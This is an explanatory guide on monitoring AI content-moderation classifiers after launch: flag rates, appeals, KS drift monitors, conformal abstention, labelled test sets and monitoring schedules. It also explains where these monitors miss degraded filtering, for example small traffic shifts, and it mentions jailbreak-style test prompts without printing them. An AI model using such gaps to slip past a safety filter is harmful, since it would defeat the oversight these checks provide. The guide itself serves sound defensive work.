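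**Human review** works best when few items need it. In the threshold example, a deployer could block messages above 0.8 and send the 80,600 messages between 0.5 and 0.8 to people. Only 1,000 of those are harmful. At 30 seconds each, reviewing all of the messages would take about 670 hours, or a day's work for 84 people. A small forum with 1,000 messages a day would have only about 80 to review, which would take 40 minutes.

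The amount of human review should depend on how well the classifier performs. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review*, which covers matching uploads against known intimate images, advises services to base the amount of review on documented performance. Ofcom expects more review when a service has set its tool to catch as much as possible, because that setting increases the risk of wrong flags.

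**Another supplier** is worth trying when the classifier lacks an important category or performs badly on one group or language. The deployer can run each candidate on the items it has already labelled, with little extra work. But the candidate that scores best will probably look better than it is. If five classifiers all have a true FNR of 10% and make independent mistakes, the one that scores best on 200 harmful items will miss only about 7.5% of them on average. The deployer should test the chosen candidate again on new items before switching.

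If none of these remedies brings the results within the limits, the deployer can launch a narrower product. It could leave out image uploads, for example, or offer the service only in the languages in which the classifier passed.

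## How can a deployer tell that a classifier has stopped working after launch?

A classifier that passed its tests before launch can get worse later because the supplier updates it, users start writing differently or a developer breaks the connection. A deployer can often see within hours that the classifier's scores have changed. But people have to label messages, including some the classifier allowed, to find out whether it is making more mistakes.

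### What flag rates, appeals and reports show

The flag rate is the easiest metric to monitor, but it can barely change when a classifier fails seriously. In the earlier example of one million messages, the classifier flags 36,790, of which 3,955 are harmful. Suppose an update raises its false negative rate (FNR) from 20.9% to 60%. It now catches only 2,000 harmful messages but still wrongly flags 32,835 harmless ones, so the total falls by only 5%, and a public holiday could easily cause a larger drop.

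The classifier's average confidence may be no more helpful, since it fell only slightly in Sahoo and colleagues' disputed simulation.

Appeals and user reports come from a biased sample of users, so they can show only a minimum number of classifier errors, not the overall error rate. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) gives the example of a platform that removes one million items, aims to be wrong about no more than 3% of them, and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. If those reversals were all correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, however few users appealed. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals restored items that had been correctly removed, for example out of goodwill.

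Confirmed reports put a similar minimum on missed harm:

share of harmful content caught ≤ correct blocks / (correct blocks + confirmed misses)

If reviewers confirm 3,955 correct blocks and 300 reported misses, the classifier caught at most 93% of the harmful messages, so its FNR is at least 7%. The true FNR in the example is 20.9%. A deployer that hasn't reviewed its blocks would have to assume all 36,790 were correct, and could conclude only that the FNR is at least 0.8%.

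A low count of successful appeals proves very little. Users may not bother to appeal, and a platform can lower the count by granting fewer appeals. If the staff who decide appeals misread the policy in the same way as the classifier, they will also reject valid ones. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, present the method only in theory and haven't tried it on real records. The method also requires the deployer to match each reversal to the batch of blocks it came from. Comparing this month's reversals with this month's blocks can create a false alarm if the number of blocks has just fallen.

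### Comparing recent scores with old ones

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) monitor uses all the scores, not just those above the threshold. The deployer saves a set of scores from a period when the classifier was working well, called the reference. The monitor compares it with a window of the most recent scores, such as the last 100. For every possible score *x*, it calculates the share of each set at or below *x*, and it keeps the largest gap:

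*D* = largest value of | share of recent scores ≤ *x* − share of reference scores ≤ *x* |

It raises an alarm if *D* passes a set limit. Here is a short example, using four values of *x*.

| Score *x* | Reference scores at or below *x* | Recent scores at or below *x* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 52% | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 60% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 82% | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 99% | 95% | 0.04 |

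The largest gap is 0.25. Whether that should trigger an alarm depends partly on how often the monitor checks. For a single comparison of two sets of 100 scores, the textbook limit is about 0.19, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time. But the monitor makes a new comparison after every message, so even unchanged traffic will eventually exceed that limit.

Leong therefore set the limit by experiment. He ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest gap in each stream, and chose a limit that only about 3% of those gaps exceeded. For one classifier, the limit was 0.292 with a reference of 100 scores and 0.187 with 500. The gap of 0.25 in the table would trigger an alarm only with the larger reference. When Leong gradually changed 30% of the traffic, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with the smaller reference and in all 10 with the larger one. Saving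 a few hundred more scores is very easy, so a deployer should use a large reference.

### How well the monitor worked

Leong tested the monitor on four classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two small models he had trained further, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, then switched to 300 of a different kind. The five kinds included reworded harmful requests, requests in Singlish (a mix of English and other languages spoken in Singapore) and real prompts people had written to get around a chatbot's rules. With 20 random orderings and two window sizes, this made 800 tests.

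The monitor passed a test if it raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a separate stream of harmless prompts. It passed 694 of the 800 tests, or 86.8%. It raised an alarm in every stream that changed, so all 106 failures were due to false alarms, either before the switch or on the harmless stream. It took an average of 39.7 prompts to detect the change with a window of 100, and 45.6 with a window of 200.

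The table shows the average number of prompts before an alarm for three of the five changes, and the share of harmless streams that set off a false alarm.

| Classifier | Reworded requests | Singlish | Rule-avoiding prompts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 8.0% |

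Those false alarm rates are for streams of 500 prompts. A product with one million messages a day has 2,000 such streams, which could produce 40 to 190 false alarms daily. Checking one random sample of 500 messages a day would be better, since at the same rates it would produce a false alarm every 11 to 50 days.

Varied traffic makes false alarms more common. When Leong added code, creative writing and long conversations to the harmless prompts, the share of DeBERTa's streams with a false alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting a new limit on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. He had first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. A fiction-writing app couldn't remove such prompts, and the classifier's errors on them would be a much bigger problem than the monitor's false alarms.

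### A changed score is not a mistake

These results show that the monitor detects changes in scores, not lost accuracy. Leong's streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm, because its scores would have jumped. If a classifier hadn't recognised the new prompts as harmful, it might have kept scoring them low, and no alarm would have gone off.

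One of the five changes shows this by accident. It was meant to hide harmful requests inside long harmless texts, but Leong's software cut every text to 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 texts contained nothing harmful. The monitor still passed 143 of the 160 tests with these texts, mostly by detecting that people were sending a different kind of harmless text.

The monitor is also weak when only a small part of the traffic changes. If a share *m* of messages changes, the underlying gap can't be larger than *m*. Suppose 0.5% of messages are harmful, and an update makes the classifier score them all zero. The classifier is now useless, but the gap has grown by at most 0.005, far below either of Leong's limits. Even for a single comparison, the deployer would need about 150,000 scores in each set to distinguish a gap of 0.005 from chance, and ordinary changes in traffic would probably hide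 it.

In Leong's simulations, about 20% of the traffic had to change before the monitor detected it at least 80% of the time. A method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until their total passes a limit, could detect a change in 4% of the traffic after about 930 messages. But its false alarm rate is unpredictable. On mixed harmless traffic, it raised a false alarm in every stream in one run and in 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong couldn't explain the difference.

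A KS monitor is therefore most useful as a low-effort signal to investigate. After an alarm, the deployer can check for a new feature, a new group of users or a new classifier version. Many identical scores suggest a broken connection, such as code that records empty replies as 1.0. If none of these explains the alarm, people should label a sample of recent messages before saving a new reference. Otherwise, the monitor will treat the classifier's new mistakes as normal.

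### Letting the classifier abstain

After an alarm, a product could let its classifier abstain, which means passing a message to a person instead of deciding. Conformal abstention is a way to choose which messages to pass on:

1. The deployer takes a few hundred labelled messages and calculates how wrong the classifier was about each one. If it gave the correct label a probability of 0.8, the error is 0.2.
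2. It finds the error that 90% of these messages don't exceed, say 0.3.
3. For each new message, it keeps any label that would have an error of 0.3 or less.
4. If exactly one label remains, the product uses it. If both or neither remain, a person decides.

In this example, a message with a 0.9 probability of being harmful keeps only the label "harmful", so the product blocks it. A message with a 0.5 probability keeps neither label and goes to a person. If new messages resemble the labelled ones, about 90% of them will keep the correct label, which is called 90% coverage.

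Coverage can fall sharply when the traffic changes. For Llama Guard 3, it fell from 89% to about 18% when Leong switched to reworded harmful requests. He tried to restore it by giving more weight to the labelled messages that most resembled the new traffic. To find them, he trained a small model to tell old messages from new ones by their embeddings, and gave high weights to old messages that the model classified as new.

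This step failed for every classifier except DeBERTa, and the software didn't report an error. The embeddings contained hundreds or thousands of numbers, but there were only a few hundred messages, so the small model could separate old from new perfectly. No old message looked new, so they all got the same minimum weight, which is almost the same as not weighting them at all.

Shortening the embeddings to 32 numbers made it harder to separate old from new, and the weights became useful again. This raised coverage on the rule-avoiding prompts from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't measure how the other changes affected coverage.

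Even the successful results are weak evidence that the method would help a product. All the labelled messages were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, and no weighting of harmless messages can show how a classifier errs on harmful ones. Leong also didn't measure how often the classifier would abstain, and a system could reach 100% coverage by keeping both labels for every message and sending them all to a person. Until someone tests this, a deployer is probably better off sending people more of the messages that score near the threshold.

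### Three checks that use labels

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a fixed test set | New versions, changed settings, broken connections | New slang, topics and kinds of users |
| Labelling a continuing sample | Any loss of accuracy that affects enough messages | Small changes and rare harms |
| Running two versions side by side | Differences between versions, before the switch | Mistakes that both versions make |

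**A fixed test set** only has to be labelled once. Tian and colleagues explain that Pinterest regularly reruns the same labelled items through the same model and instructions. Because nothing should have changed, a different result points to a technical fault. Pinterest separately tests the model on newly labelled items to check whether it handles new content well.

The deployer should compare results item by item. Suppose a classifier gets 450 of 500 items right in March and 440 in April. If the two tests used different samples, a fall from 90% to 88% could easily be chance. But if they used the same items, and 15 went from right to wrong while 5 went from wrong to right, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. With a pinned open-weight classifier, even one changed decision is worth investigating.

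If the deployer changes its policy, the old labels may be wrong. Pinterest's experts relabel the whole set and compare the old labels with the new ones, which shows what the new policy changes in practice. They then judge the classifier only by the new labels.

**A continuing sample** has to include messages that the classifier allowed. Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest uses a language model to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. Pinterest uses these labels to estimate how often users see harmful content, and can detect a week-to-week change of about 5% to 6.5% in that rate. The estimate includes harmful content that the classifier missed, but it doesn't measure the classifier's false negative rate.

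A deployer can estimate in advance the smallest relative change between two weeks that its own sample would reliably detect. This is about 0.76 × *h* / *r*, where *h* is the daily estimate's margin of error and *r* is the average rate. For a rate of 0.10% with a margin of 0.02%, that is about 15%. The formula gives a best case because it assumes each day's errors are independent.

The labeller can also drift. Suppose 0.1% of items are harmful, and a language model catches 90% of them but wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.19%. If an update makes the model wrongly mark 0.2% instead, the measured rate jumps to 0.29%. That looks like a 53% rise in harm, although nothing has happened on the platform. If people regularly check the labeller's error rates, the deployer can correct for them:

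true rate = (measured rate − labeller's FPR) / (share the labeller catches − labeller's FPR)

When Pinterest sees an unusual rise, it labels the same items again and has experts check the ones that affected the estimate most.

False alarms accumulate with repeated checks, whether a deployer checks weekly or after every message. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on 52 independent weeks, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) developed tests for repeated checking in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. These tests work even if labels arrive late, and they are meant to raise an alarm only when accuracy gets significantly worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) has the same aim. A deployer without a statistician can instead require two bad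 weeks in a row before acting, unless the first result is alarming enough to act on alone.

**Running two versions side by side** saves labels because people need to look only at the messages on which the versions disagree. Suppose a deployer sends 10,000 messages to both versions:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by the old version | 10 | 130 |
| Flagged only by the new version | 12 | 10 |

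After labelling 162 messages, the deployer knows that the new version makes 120 fewer wrong flags in this sample. It also catches two more harmful messages, but a split of 12 to 10 is too close to show that it is better at catching harm. The deployer can't calculate either version's FNR from this comparison because nobody labelled the messages that both allowed.

This works only if the old version is still available. If a supplier might replace a hosted classifier without notice, the deployer should save the current version's scores on the fixed test set so that it can at least compare the new version's scores with them.

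### A schedule for a small and a large deployer

There is no standard monitoring schedule. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls best practices "nascent" and lists how often to monitor as an open question. The following schedule is a reasonable starting point for both a forum with 1,000 messages a day and a platform with one million.

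| When | Small deployer | Large deployer |
|---|---|---|
| All the time | Alert on failed or skipped checks | The same, by region and file type |
| Daily | Send 50 known items through the finished product | The same, plus a KS check on 500 random scores for each major language |
| Weekly | Review 50 flagged messages, plus all appeals and reports | Compare this week's labelled sample with last week's, and have people check some of the labels |
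| Monthly | Rerun the full test set and read the 100 riskiest allowed messages | Rerun the full test set and add newly labelled items |
| Before a new version | Compare both versions on a week of messages | Compare them on a large random sample, by language and group |
| Yearly, or after a major change to the product | Repeat the pre-launch test | Repeat it for every language and group |

At 30 seconds a message, reviewing the small deployer's weekly flags and doing the monthly reading would take less than three hours a month, plus time for appeals and reports. The deployer can use a second classifier to find the 100 riskiest allowed messages. Reading these may reveal a new insult or topic that the first classifier misses, but it can't measure the false negative rate, so the small deployer still has to repeat the full test.

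The deployer also needs to decide in advance what happens when a check fails. The person on duty should have the authority to return to the previous version of the classifier, send more messages to human reviewers or turn off a feature such as image uploads. If a daily test shows on a Friday evening that the filter is letting everything through, they shouldn't have to wait until Monday for permission.
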